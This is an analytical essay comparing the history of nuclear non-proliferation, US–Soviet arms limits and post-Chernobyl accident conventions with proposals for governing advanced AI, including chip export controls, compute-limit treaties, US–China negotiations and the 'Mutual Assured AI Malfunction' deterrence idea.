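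The treaty probably did what pressure alone could not by giving undecided countries a way to prove their restraint to one another and giving the superpowers a rule to cite when they pressed an ally. It also made a secret programme illegal as well as suspicious. But the rule depended on powerful countries caring enough to enforce it. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that competition between the United States, China and Russia is now eroding that support.

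### Export controls on reactors and on chips

India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, showed how little the NPT restricted sales to countries outside it. A supplier had to insist on safeguards for the material involved in a sale, but the buyer could run other plants without inspections. Suppliers were also competing for sales. France had agreed to sell plutonium plants to Pakistan and South Korea, and in 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and plutonium technology along with reactors.

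Seven supplier countries began meeting in London in 1975, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They included the Soviet Union and France, although France had not signed the NPT. In 1978 the group published a list of items its members would sell only under safeguards, and promised restraint in selling enrichment and plutonium technology. Under American pressure, France dropped both of its plutonium deals. Since 1992 members have also required most buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. The rules are voluntary, and the group made an exception for India in 2008 because the United States wanted one.

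The United States began its broad controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022. The two systems differ in several ways:

| | Nuclear suppliers | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted them | India's 1974 test | American concern about China's military and AI progress |
| Who takes part | 48 governments, including Russia and China | The United States, with help from Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea |
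| Main target | Countries that refuse full inspection | China |
| How a buyer qualifies | By accepting inspectors | By getting an American licence, where one is needed |

The chip supply is easier to control, as Belfield argues, because so few companies are involved. The nuclear system is politically stronger because the leading rivals belong to it. But China has no reason to help enforce chip controls that target it, and Huawei is already developing alternatives.

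Commercial interest can weaken export controls on both nuclear technology and AI chips. In 2024, Belfield expected bipartisan support to keep the US chip controls in place for the foreseeable future. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended them with a rule that let close allies buy advanced chips freely, limited sales to most other countries, and barred sales to countries such as China. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply with it. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful AI chip but not its newest, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Commercial interest also tempted France and West Germany to export nuclear technology in the 1970s, but the United States, then the biggest supplier, was urging the others to stop.

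### Plans for an AI treaty

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would adapt the NPT's rule on sales by reserving the most advanced chips for certified countries. It would start with a register of chips, based on reports from as few as six companies, and later add audits and security features in the chips. Members would wait until these were in place before cutting off countries that stayed out. The rules would cover about one chip in 400,000, so they would not apply to phones and ordinary computers.

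Belfield thinks countries with strict rules would want to join to stop others from becoming "compute havens", where developers could escape regulation as companies escape tax. Belfield also argues that a country that hoarded chips would soon fall behind, because chips go out of date so quickly. Belfield concedes that many people might see the scheme as unfair for the same reasons they object to the NPT, and that Gulf states with big plans for AI might resent it. China would probably see it as hostile. Belfield replies that China has no way to get the best chips under existing controls, whereas under this agreement any country willing to prove its compliance could get them.

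The "NPT+" plan by Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues, which Hatz lists among the alternatives to intrusive monitoring, is closer to what the superpowers did in the 1960s. A few great powers would keep the most advanced AI to themselves, agree on norms for using it, and share the economic benefits with everyone else. They could share the benefits by letting other countries use models that run on computers in the great powers' territory.

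Great powers might accept a plan to stop a powerful technology from spreading to more countries because it protects their position. Such a plan is also easier to check, since officials can track goods crossing a border without seeing what happens inside each country. Cheating does less damage too, because the tenth country to get the technology changes the balance of power much less than the first.

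But NPT+ assumes that its members can tolerate one another's AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that nuclear weapons had diminishing returns, because an extra warhead added little once each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. If more capable AI continues to bring large advantages, the members will keep racing, and excluding other countries will not make that race safer.

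*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, argues that traditional arms control is unsuitable for AI that matches human abilities. It proposes an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Separating them would be hard because the same technology writes code for both hospitals and armies.

### Kahn and Horowitz's objections

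Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, who have both worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, reject the whole approach. In their 2025 AI Frontiers article, they describe the non-proliferation regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get without them. They give three reasons why AI is different.

AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, and most of its military uses are not weapons. Fission matters politically mainly because of the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Restricting AI would therefore deprive every country of far more than giving up the bomb did.

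AI can also be copied. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, but smugglers have moved them to China in large numbers, and Kahn and Horowitz expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that developers need. Technical knowledge, unlike uranium, can be shared without limit.

Kahn and Horowitz's remaining objection is that AI's strategic value grows by degrees, whereas nuclear weapons have a threshold, since even one old, crude bomb transforms a country's position. A model slightly behind the best is good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, so restricting only the most advanced models would leave most of the important uses uncontrolled. They accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might create a threshold by giving its first owner a lasting lead, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

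They conclude that export controls can delay the spread of AI but cannot stop it. They prefer to build on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

### A treaty for only the most capable systems

The general-purpose objection is very strong against a treaty that restricts AI as a whole. A country gains from AI whatever its neighbours do, so in the terms used earlier, $v$ exceeds $c$ for almost every country. Great powers would have to bribe or coerce nearly every government, and Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that no pair of them could manage that.

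This objection is weaker against a treaty that covers only the training of frontier models. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could require hundreds of billions of dollars. Most countries will never attempt one, just as Nepal was never going to build a bomb, and they could promise not to if they had reliable access to the resulting models. But that access would have to be far more dependable than nuclear trade has been under Article IV. If a country ran its hospitals on an American model, the US government could cut off its access, so the country might prefer a weaker model that nobody could turn off.

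The ease of copying AI is a harder problem. Nuclear knowledge spread too. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But Pakistan needed about a decade to build working plants and enrich enough uranium, whereas someone who steals a model's weights can run it as soon as they have the chips. An AI treaty would therefore need an equivalent of Article I that barred members from publishing the weights of their most capable models and required them to guard those weights well. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND and reports that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, which would probably keep out organised criminals.

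Nuclear capability comes in degrees, as the value of AI does. Japan could build a bomb much faster than Nepal could. The NPT's negotiators needed a legal line somewhere and drew it at owning an explosive device, and Iran has shown how close to that line a member can get. Negotiators could also draw a line for AI, although they would not have a test explosion to show that someone had crossed it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, has drafted such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit the compute used in training, track AI chips and check what they are used for, while letting people keep today's AI. It covers fewer systems than a general non-proliferation treaty but restricts the leading countries more. The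 NPT let the superpowers keep their bombs and build more, whereas this agreement would hold the United States and China to the same limits as everyone else. Scher and colleagues believe their measures would have worked if governments had adopted them in 2025, but admit that the political will did not exist.

A limit on compute also loses its grip over time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. If a dangerous capability takes $C$ operations to train today and the treaty's limit is $L$, the capability slips under the limit after

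$$t = 8\log_2(C/L) \text{ months.}$$

At that rate, a capability that now needs ten times the limit would fall within it in about 27 months. The plutonium needed for a bomb has fallen much less, from about 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb to about 4 in what modern designs can use. Because AI's requirements fall so quickly, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, which means policing what scientists work on as well as how many chips they use. Without such a ban, negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each cut would give more companies and countries something to lose.

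## US–Soviet arms limits and the question of parity

The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not limit how many nuclear weapons the United States and the Soviet Union could build. They first agreed to limit their arsenals in May 1972, when neither could hope to win a nuclear war. Some analysts conclude that rivals limit a weapon only at parity (rough equality of strategic strength), or once one of them has given up on winning. If so, the American lead in AI is an obstacle to any agreement with China.

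### Why missile defence looked dangerous

By the late 1960s, each superpower could suffer a surprise nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's cities with the weapons that survived. This gave both a strong reason not to strike first and made having more weapons than the other side much less useful.

Missile defence threatened to upset this. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and its enemy has 80 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead. If the country launches all its warheads, 920 get through. But if the enemy strikes first and destroys 90 percent of them, the country can retaliate with only 100, of which 20 get through. The interceptors would stop 8 percent of a full attack but 80 percent of the retaliation, so they would be most useful to whichever side struck first. Each side might then fire early in a crisis for fear of losing its missiles, and even without a crisis each would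 build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences.

When Robert McNamara put this reasoning to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack immoral. Five years later, the Soviet Union nevertheless signed a treaty that restricted missile defences.

### The agreements of 1972

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, banned nationwide missile defences. It let each country defend two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. The Soviet Union defended Moscow. The United States built a site in North Dakota and shut it down within months after it became operational.

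The other agreement, often called SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 launchers on land and the United States with 1,054. It allowed the Soviet Union 950 launchers on submarines and the United States 710. Nixon could accept these unequal limits because the agreement did not count warheads, and the United States was already fitting several to each missile.

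Each country monitored the other with its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with the other side's satellites or hide launchers from them. Satellite photographs could show a missile silo but not how many warheads were inside. The negotiators therefore limited launchers but not warheads, and both sides added thousands of warheads over the next decade.

Fear of an unstable balance was only one motive. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as reasons to negotiate, and finds all three in Nixon's handling of the ABM Treaty. The advantage was that Nixon was trading away an American missile defence programme that Congress might have stopped funding, since the Senate had kept it alive by a single vote in 1969.

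### From satellites to inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to Chris McGuire's *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Trucks carried many of these missiles and could hide them from satellites, so the treaty let inspectors visit bases and watch the missiles being destroyed. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories.

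New START, signed in 2010, went further by letting inspectors count the warheads on individual missiles. The warheads stayed under covers that hid their design.

| Agreement | Main limits on each side | Means of checking | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Two defended sites, later one, with 100 interceptors each | Satellites | US withdrew, 2002 |
| SALT I, 1972 | Existing missile launchers, with some replacement | Satellites | Expired, 1977 |
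| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles of 500–5,500 km range | Satellites and on-site inspection | US withdrew, 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in all | Satellites, data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year | Expired, February 2026 |

President George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty because he wanted defences against countries such as North Korea. Russia then abandoned a treaty on multiple warheads that had not taken effect, and later developed weapons designed to get past American defences. The United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed, was free to build such missiles.

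President Biden extended New START for five years in 2021 without conditions, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired without a successor. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, blames the war in Ukraine and American worries that China's nuclear build-up had made the US arsenal too small. The United States and Russia still had roughly equal arsenals when they let the treaty lapse, so parity was not enough to preserve it.

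Parity is also harder to define among three powers. If the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as the United States and China combined, both can succeed only if China has none.

### What inspectors might learn

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, doesn't fully explain the rarity of arms control, because a country can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But a visit that proves a base holds no banned missiles may also show an enemy how to attack it. Inspection has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country is tempted to exploit what it learns. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

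In their model, one country may try to arm in secret while another watches. Each attempt costs $k$ and succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If it fails, the watching country detects it with probability $\tau$. Let $G$ be what a newly armed cheat gains compared with being punished, and $S$ the value that the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or war. Leaving out the model's discount for delay, a deal without inspectors can hold if

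$$[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \lambda G-k.$$

The left side is the most that a cheat can expect to lose through exposure. This includes losses from successful attempts, because the model assumes that nobody can hide a finished weapon. If $\lambda = 0.1$, $k = 0.2$, $G = 10$ and $S = 2$, the watching country must detect at least a third of failed attempts. It needs inspectors only if its satellites and spies can't detect that many, and inspections may reveal military weaknesses.

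Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors because spies and newspapers could see the ships under construction. They failed to limit aircraft. Civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so only inspectors could have checked a limit. Britain did not want foreigners to discover what the head of its navy ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard".

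The conflict between inspection and secrecy also nearly prevented the INF Treaty. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The final arrangement relied partly on a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Gorbachev's government decided that the Soviet military was mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

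Coe and Vaynman also point out that talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, whereas SALT I succeeded once satellites had improved. But the United States had about four times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union in 1964, and the Soviet Union had caught up by 1972. Satellites improved and the two sides reached parity over the same period, so we cannot tell from this comparison which change mattered more.

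AI looks more like interwar aircraft than battleships, because a data centre can switch from civilian to military work without visible change. *Proving the Negative*, in War on the Rocks, discusses a possible deal in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Records that proved a data centre was not hiding a training run might also reveal how its owner trains models. AI tools could help inspectors find cheating, but could also extract more secrets from the same records. According to the article, such a deal is most plausible when neither country can be sure that a lead will last.

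### Parity and the nuclear taboo

McGuire argues in the Council on Foreign Relations article that every past agreement between two powers to limit strategic weapons came at parity or after one side had concluded that it could not win. The main example of a concession is the INF Treaty, which abolished missiles in which the Soviet Union had a large advantage and spared the air- and sea-launched ones in which the United States led. McGuire says the Soviet Union accepted these terms because Gorbachev could no longer afford the arms race.

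The claim holds only if parity is defined very loosely. McGuire counts the 1963 test ban as a case of parity because both sides had by then carried out many tests, but the United States had about 28,000 warheads that year and the Soviet Union about 4,000. In 1972 the United States still had more than twice as many long-range warheads, but each side could destroy the other regardless of the exact numbers. Rivals may therefore be able to agree while one is ahead, as long as the one ahead cannot expect its lead to bring victory.

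Domestic politics may also matter. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises Vaynman's later book on how leadership changes and unrest can make agreements possible. Gorbachev's coming to power in 1985 fits both her account and McGuire's.

Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) attributes nuclear restraint to a moral norm. Tannenwald argues that revulsion against nuclear weapons grew after 1945, partly through public protest, until leaders hardly considered using them. Deterrence alone cannot easily explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons against enemies that had none, such as North Vietnam or, in 1991, Iraq.

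The taboo explains the absence of nuclear attacks better than it explains arms limits. The superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads while the taboo was taking hold, and SALT I protected their ability to retaliate. The taboo may also be fragile. In survey experiments published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that many Americans would support a nuclear strike if they thought it would work better than a conventional one.

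Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, suggests that a treaty could attach a similar stigma to especially dangerous uses of AI. McNamara accepts that this stigma would be harder to maintain because AI is easier to copy. A taboo also needs a line that people recognise. The use of a nuclear weapon is obvious, but millions of people use AI every day, so a taboo would have to apply to particular acts, such as letting an AI system launch a nuclear missile.

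### The American lead in AI

Most estimates put the best Chinese models between six months and a year behind the best American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's average of about seven months and adds two months because American companies often hold back their strongest models. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* gives only two or three months, with no explanation of how the figure was reached.

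The gap in compute is much larger. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. The ratio is closer to five to one for all AI supercomputers in each country. The institute calculates that a sixteenfold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

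China's own chip production is smaller still. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expected it to supply about 2 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms produce. Mahmood (2026) puts the figure at 4 percent in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*.

President Trump thinks the US lead in AI is longer. On 26 September 2026, as Xi Jinping left Washington after a summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead by at least a year, and that some people said two. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, adding that the United States would not slow down. Even the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed when only it had nuclear weapons, promised that it would eventually give up that advantage.

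### Widening the lead before negotiating

McGuire wants the United States to extend its lead before it seeks an agreement. McGuire proposed this before Trump's meeting with Xi in Beijing earlier in 2026, and again during the September summit. McGuire argues that tighter export controls could increase the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. China would then conclude that it could not catch up, and would accept a deal rather than wait for a worse one. Mahmood later attributed this view to "US policymakers" without naming McGuire, which makes a former official's proposal look like government policy.

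Arithmetic counts against the proposal. If China advances at a fraction $r$ of the American pace, the lead grows by $1-r$ months each month, so widening it from 8 months to 24 takes

$$\frac{16}{1-r} \text{ months.}$$

Building that lead would take 16 months if Chinese progress stopped completely and 32 months if it halved. An 18-month lead would take at least 10 months. American models would keep improving during that time, without the limits the agreement is supposed to impose. Dario Amodei warned about what AI agents might do in the next six to twelve months.

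A longer lead could also make the United States less willing to make a deal. McGuire expects it to offer "modest constraints" on its own AI, but Trump has treated even the present lead as a reason not to open up. Tighter controls might speed up China's chip programme. McGuire hopes China will repeat Gorbachev's concession, but Gorbachev governed a failing economy.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to pressure China, through "the threat of throttling", into a mutual deal on the pace of AI development. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that McGuire treats talks about reducing risk as an arms control negotiation, although countries can reduce some risks without limiting anyone's models.

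ChinaTalk questions whether the United States needs an agreement before it slows down. Because Chinese developers learn so much from American models, they would probably slow down somewhat too. Restricting American companies' compute would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. That makes a modest American slowdown less risky than Trump suggests. But the slowdown does not help if Chinese developers can reach the dangerous capabilities on their own a year later.

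### Fear of losing control

A shared danger could make limits attractive even without parity. If AI escaped human control, the country that built it first might suffer as much as everyone else. *America First Meets Safety First*, an AI Frontiers article by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, and a co-author, makes a version of this case. It notes that the superpowers signed arms agreements and set up hotlines while competing hard for nuclear dominance, and argues that the United States and China could do the same for AI. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, a plan that Bill wrote with the help of an AI model, appears on the China newsletter Sinocism. It would start the dialogue with risks to which the two countries are "mutually vulnerable".

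Suppose that racing, compared with accepting limits on both sides, raises a country's chance of winning by $q$ and the chance of a disaster by $r$. If winning is worth $W$ and a disaster costs the country $D$, the country should prefer limits when

$$rD > qW.$$

If a disaster would be ten times as bad as victory would be good, even a leading country that could raise its chance of winning by 30 percentage points by racing should accept limits once racing adds more than 3 points to the risk of disaster. Shared fear of disaster would also make verification easier. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it lowers $G$, because a country gains less from a secret project that might destroy it too, so monitors do not have to catch as many attempts.

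Nobody can measure $r$, which weakens this argument. Soviet and American leaders could count each other's missiles, whereas experts disagree enormously about the risk of losing control of AI. Mahmood reports that China's top spy chief has called AI a serious threat to the Communist Party's rule, but a government with that fear might want tighter control over its own citizens' AI rather than a treaty. Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax. Shared fear could in principle replace parity, but there is little sign yet that either leader is frightened enough.

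China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that, before the conditions for broader controls exist, the two governments could agree on narrower measures, such as keeping AI from helping people make biological weapons.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals could restrain each other through threats. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the AI data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, which works as follows:

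1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might overpower every rival, and a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone.
2. Rivals would therefore rather risk a confrontation than let such a project succeed.
3. They could disrupt it, first with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and if necessary by bombing data centres.
4. Knowing this, each state would hold back from a bid for dominance, and might agree to inspections to avoid being attacked by mistake.

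If MAIM worked, China could deter the United States without matching its compute, as long as it could damage American data centres. The Soviet Union could likewise deter the United States with fewer warheads.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Delaney, argues that MAIM lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a state could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify a war. Hendrycks has proposed a red line at thousands of AI agents doing fully automated AI research. He expects that such research would be detectable and would take months to produce superintelligence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, the institute that drafted the superintelligence treaty, calls this red line the latest possible point at which to react. It also finds the plan circular, because states need inspections to know when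 to threaten sabotage, but are supposed to get those inspections by threatening it.

Sabotage might also do too little. MIRI cites Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges but probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI developers can restore earlier versions of a model and rebuild data centres. In the war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued at a slower pace.

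More effective attacks would be more dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a 2018 US policy review left open the option of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so fear of retaliation might deter China from carrying out its threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if states protected their AI projects well against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that situation would be very unstable.

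Defenders of MAIM reply that states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone recommends it. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that a rival could regard building superintelligence as an act of war, because it might lead to weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the paper accepted that nuclear deterrence is more stable than MAIM, but said states could agree to keep their AI projects vulnerable by concentrating their compute in large sites and not fortifying them. Such an agreement would resemble the ABM Treaty, but would restrict the fortification of data centres instead of missile defences.

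The ABM Treaty was easier to accept because it limited systems that protected against little besides a nuclear attack. AI companies, by contrast, need to protect their data centres against criminals and terrorists as well as rival states, and an agreement to stop AI from spreading would require them to guard their model weights even more closely. MAIM would also make Coe and Vaynman's problem worse, since a list of data centres for inspectors would also be a list of targets. MIRI would prefer to set the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could see that line more easily, but respecting it would mean giving up much of the AI that both countries are now trying to build.

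## Accident warnings after Chernobyl

A government gives up much less by promising to warn other countries about accidents than by limiting its missiles or data centres. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986, governments wrote two treaties on warning and assistance within five months. No other nuclear disaster led to a treaty so quickly. The United States and China have also begun their AI diplomacy with warnings, agreeing in September 2026 to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

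### Two days of silence

At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test. The operators were running it at very low power with most of its control rods pulled out. In this type of reactor, the chain reaction speeds up when the cooling water boils away. The rods also had graphite tips, which briefly sped up the reaction further when the operators pushed them back in. The surge blew the reactor open, and the core burned for about ten days. Two workers died within hours, and 28 more workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness over the next few months.

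At first Moscow was badly informed too. The plant's managers reported low radiation, partly because many of their instruments could not read above 3.6 roentgens an hour, while levels near the reactor were thousands of times higher. Buses evacuated the nearly 50,000 residents of neighbouring Pripyat about 36 hours after the explosion, but the government still did not tell other countries or the rest of its own public about the accident.

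On the morning of 28 April, a worker's contaminated shoes set off an alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish power station about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl. The staff suspected a leak at their own plant until other Swedish sites found the same contamination and the wind direction indicated that it came from the Soviet Union. Officials in Moscow told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. That evening, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences. Mikhail Gorbachev did not speak publicly about the accident until 14 May.

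The delay mattered most for iodine-131, which reaches children through milk, as strontium-90 does, and collects in their thyroid glands. It has a half-life of eight days. If radioactive decay alone reduces the contamination in milk, a family that stops drinking it after $t$ days avoids a fraction

$$2^{-t/8}$$

of the dose it would otherwise have received. Stopping after one day avoids 92 percent of the dose, and stopping after 24 days avoids only an eighth. Poland acted on its own measurements and began giving out protective iodine on 29 April, eventually to about 18 million people. Many Soviet villagers went on drinking the milk. By 2005 doctors had found more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people who had been children or teenagers in the affected parts of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. UN scientists attribute a large share of these cases to the milk, though few of the patients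 had died.

Caesium-137, which lasts much longer, settled on upland pastures as far away as Wales. The British government restricted the sale of sheep from nearly 10,000 farms and lifted the last restrictions in 2012.

### The conventions on warning and assistance

On 5 May, the leaders of the seven largest Western economies called for a treaty on reporting accidents, and Gorbachev made a similar proposal in his speech nine days later. Experts drafted two conventions in Vienna in less than four weeks that summer. The IAEA's members adopted both on 26 September, and the Soviet Union signed them the same day. The drafters worked fast partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the same subjects in 1984 and 1985, so they mainly had to turn existing advice into obligations.

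The Convention on Early Notification covers accidents at any reactor, including those on ships, and at other sites that handle nuclear fuel, waste or radioactive sources. A country must give warning, even if no one has been hurt, when radioactive material has escaped or probably will, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The convention sets no numerical threshold, so the country where the accident happened judges whether the release is serious enough to report. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

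The country must notify the IAEA and any countries that may be affected "forthwith", giving the time, the place and the nature of the accident. It must then send whatever it knows about:

- the cause and how the accident is likely to develop
- what escaped, how much, and how high it rose
- the weather
- radiation measurements
- the steps it is taking to protect people outside the site

The country where the accident happened has to keep its information about the accident up to date and answer questions from the countries affected. Every member country names a contact point staffed at all hours.

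Under the Convention on Assistance, any member can ask for help with a radiation emergency, even if the accident happened elsewhere. A country that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it is free to refuse. The requesting country directs the work on its own territory and may have to repay the costs.

Neither convention has inspectors or penalties. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a product of fission. Scientists from many countries traced it to the southern Urals and considered Mayak, a Russian complex that reprocesses spent fuel, the most likely source. Russia denied an accident at the site and never sent a notification. Because the levels in Europe were harmless, Russia could also have argued that the notification convention did not apply.

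Countries took longer to agree on rules for preventing accidents than on rules for reporting them. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, applies to civilian power stations on land. Each member must assess the safety of its plants, prepare for emergencies, and have a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. Members also take part in a peer review every three years. Each country reports on its own plants, the others send written questions, and delegates discuss the answers in closed meetings. A country that does badly risks embarrassment in front of foreign regulators, but the other members cannot fine it or close its reactors.

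### Accidents that led to less

Earlier and later accidents had weaker diplomatic results.

| Accident | Effects abroad | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 | None known | Concealment for over thirty years |
| Windscale, Britain, 1957 | Traces of fallout in Europe | A British inspectorate |
| Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | None of significance | An industry institute and stricter domestic rules |
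| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | Contaminated food and pasture in many countries | Two conventions within five months |
| Fukushima, Japan, 2011 | Traces in other countries, and contamination of the Pacific | An IAEA action plan and, in 2015, a declaration |

In the Kyshtym accident, a tank of liquid waste at Mayak exploded after its cooling failed. The contamination stretched some 300 kilometres but stayed inside the Soviet Union, which evacuated about 10,000 people without telling them why. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described the disaster in a British magazine in 1976, and the Soviet government admitted it in 1989. The CIA had known for years and had also kept quiet, perhaps because the news would have frightened Americans who lived near similar plants.

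The institute that American operators founded after Three Mile Island ranks their plants privately and shares its ratings with the industry's insurer, so a plant with a poor rating pays more for insurance. Chernobyl led operating companies worldwide to found a similar association in 1989, without a treaty.

Fukushima is harder to classify. Three reactors melted down after a tsunami cut off their power, but Japan informed the IAEA within hours and the wind carried most of the radioactive material out to sea. Switzerland proposed amending the 1994 convention to require that new plants be designed to prevent long-term contamination outside the site and that existing plants be upgraded towards the same goal. The United States and several other countries opposed the amendment, and the members settled for a non-binding declaration with the same aims.

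Harm across borders fits this pattern fairly well. A government whose accident affects only its own people can deal with it, or hide it, without consulting anyone. Chernobyl gave farmers in Bavaria and reindeer herders in Norway a grievance that their governments could not settle alone. But five accidents are a small sample, and Chernobyl was also the worst of them. Existing guidelines also helped bring about the conventions, as did Gorbachev's wish to repair his country's reputation after its silence about the accident. The conventions were already in place when the Fukushima accident happened, so the lack of a new treaty afterward partly reflects their success.

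The 1986 conventions required little of governments, which probably mattered as much. Chernobyl had shown that neighbours would detect a large release within days anyway, so a government that promised to report one gave up little secrecy. Rules on reactor design would have cost money and restricted national choices, and governments resisted them even after Fukushima. The Soviet Union also paid no compensation to the affected countries.

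### The Moscow–Washington hotline

The 1986 conventions help countries limit the harm from an accident, whereas the 1963 hotline between Moscow and Washington was meant to prevent a misunderstanding from starting a war. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages had taken about twelve hours to reach Kennedy, so the two governments linked their capitals by teleprinter. They chose text over a telephone because leaders speaking through interpreters could easily misunderstand each other.

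Leaders used the hotline when an event looked like an attack or might lead to one. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that the American aircraft flying towards the fighting were only going to investigate. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, published by War on the Rocks in 2026, reports that the United States used it again during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, and that Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

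The 1963 agreement set up the equipment but did not require either side to send a message. In 1971 the superpowers promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. In 1987 they added permanent centres in Washington and Moscow for exchanging notifications, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents, according to War on the Rocks. It had taken fifty years to put together the equipment, the staff and the list of events to report.

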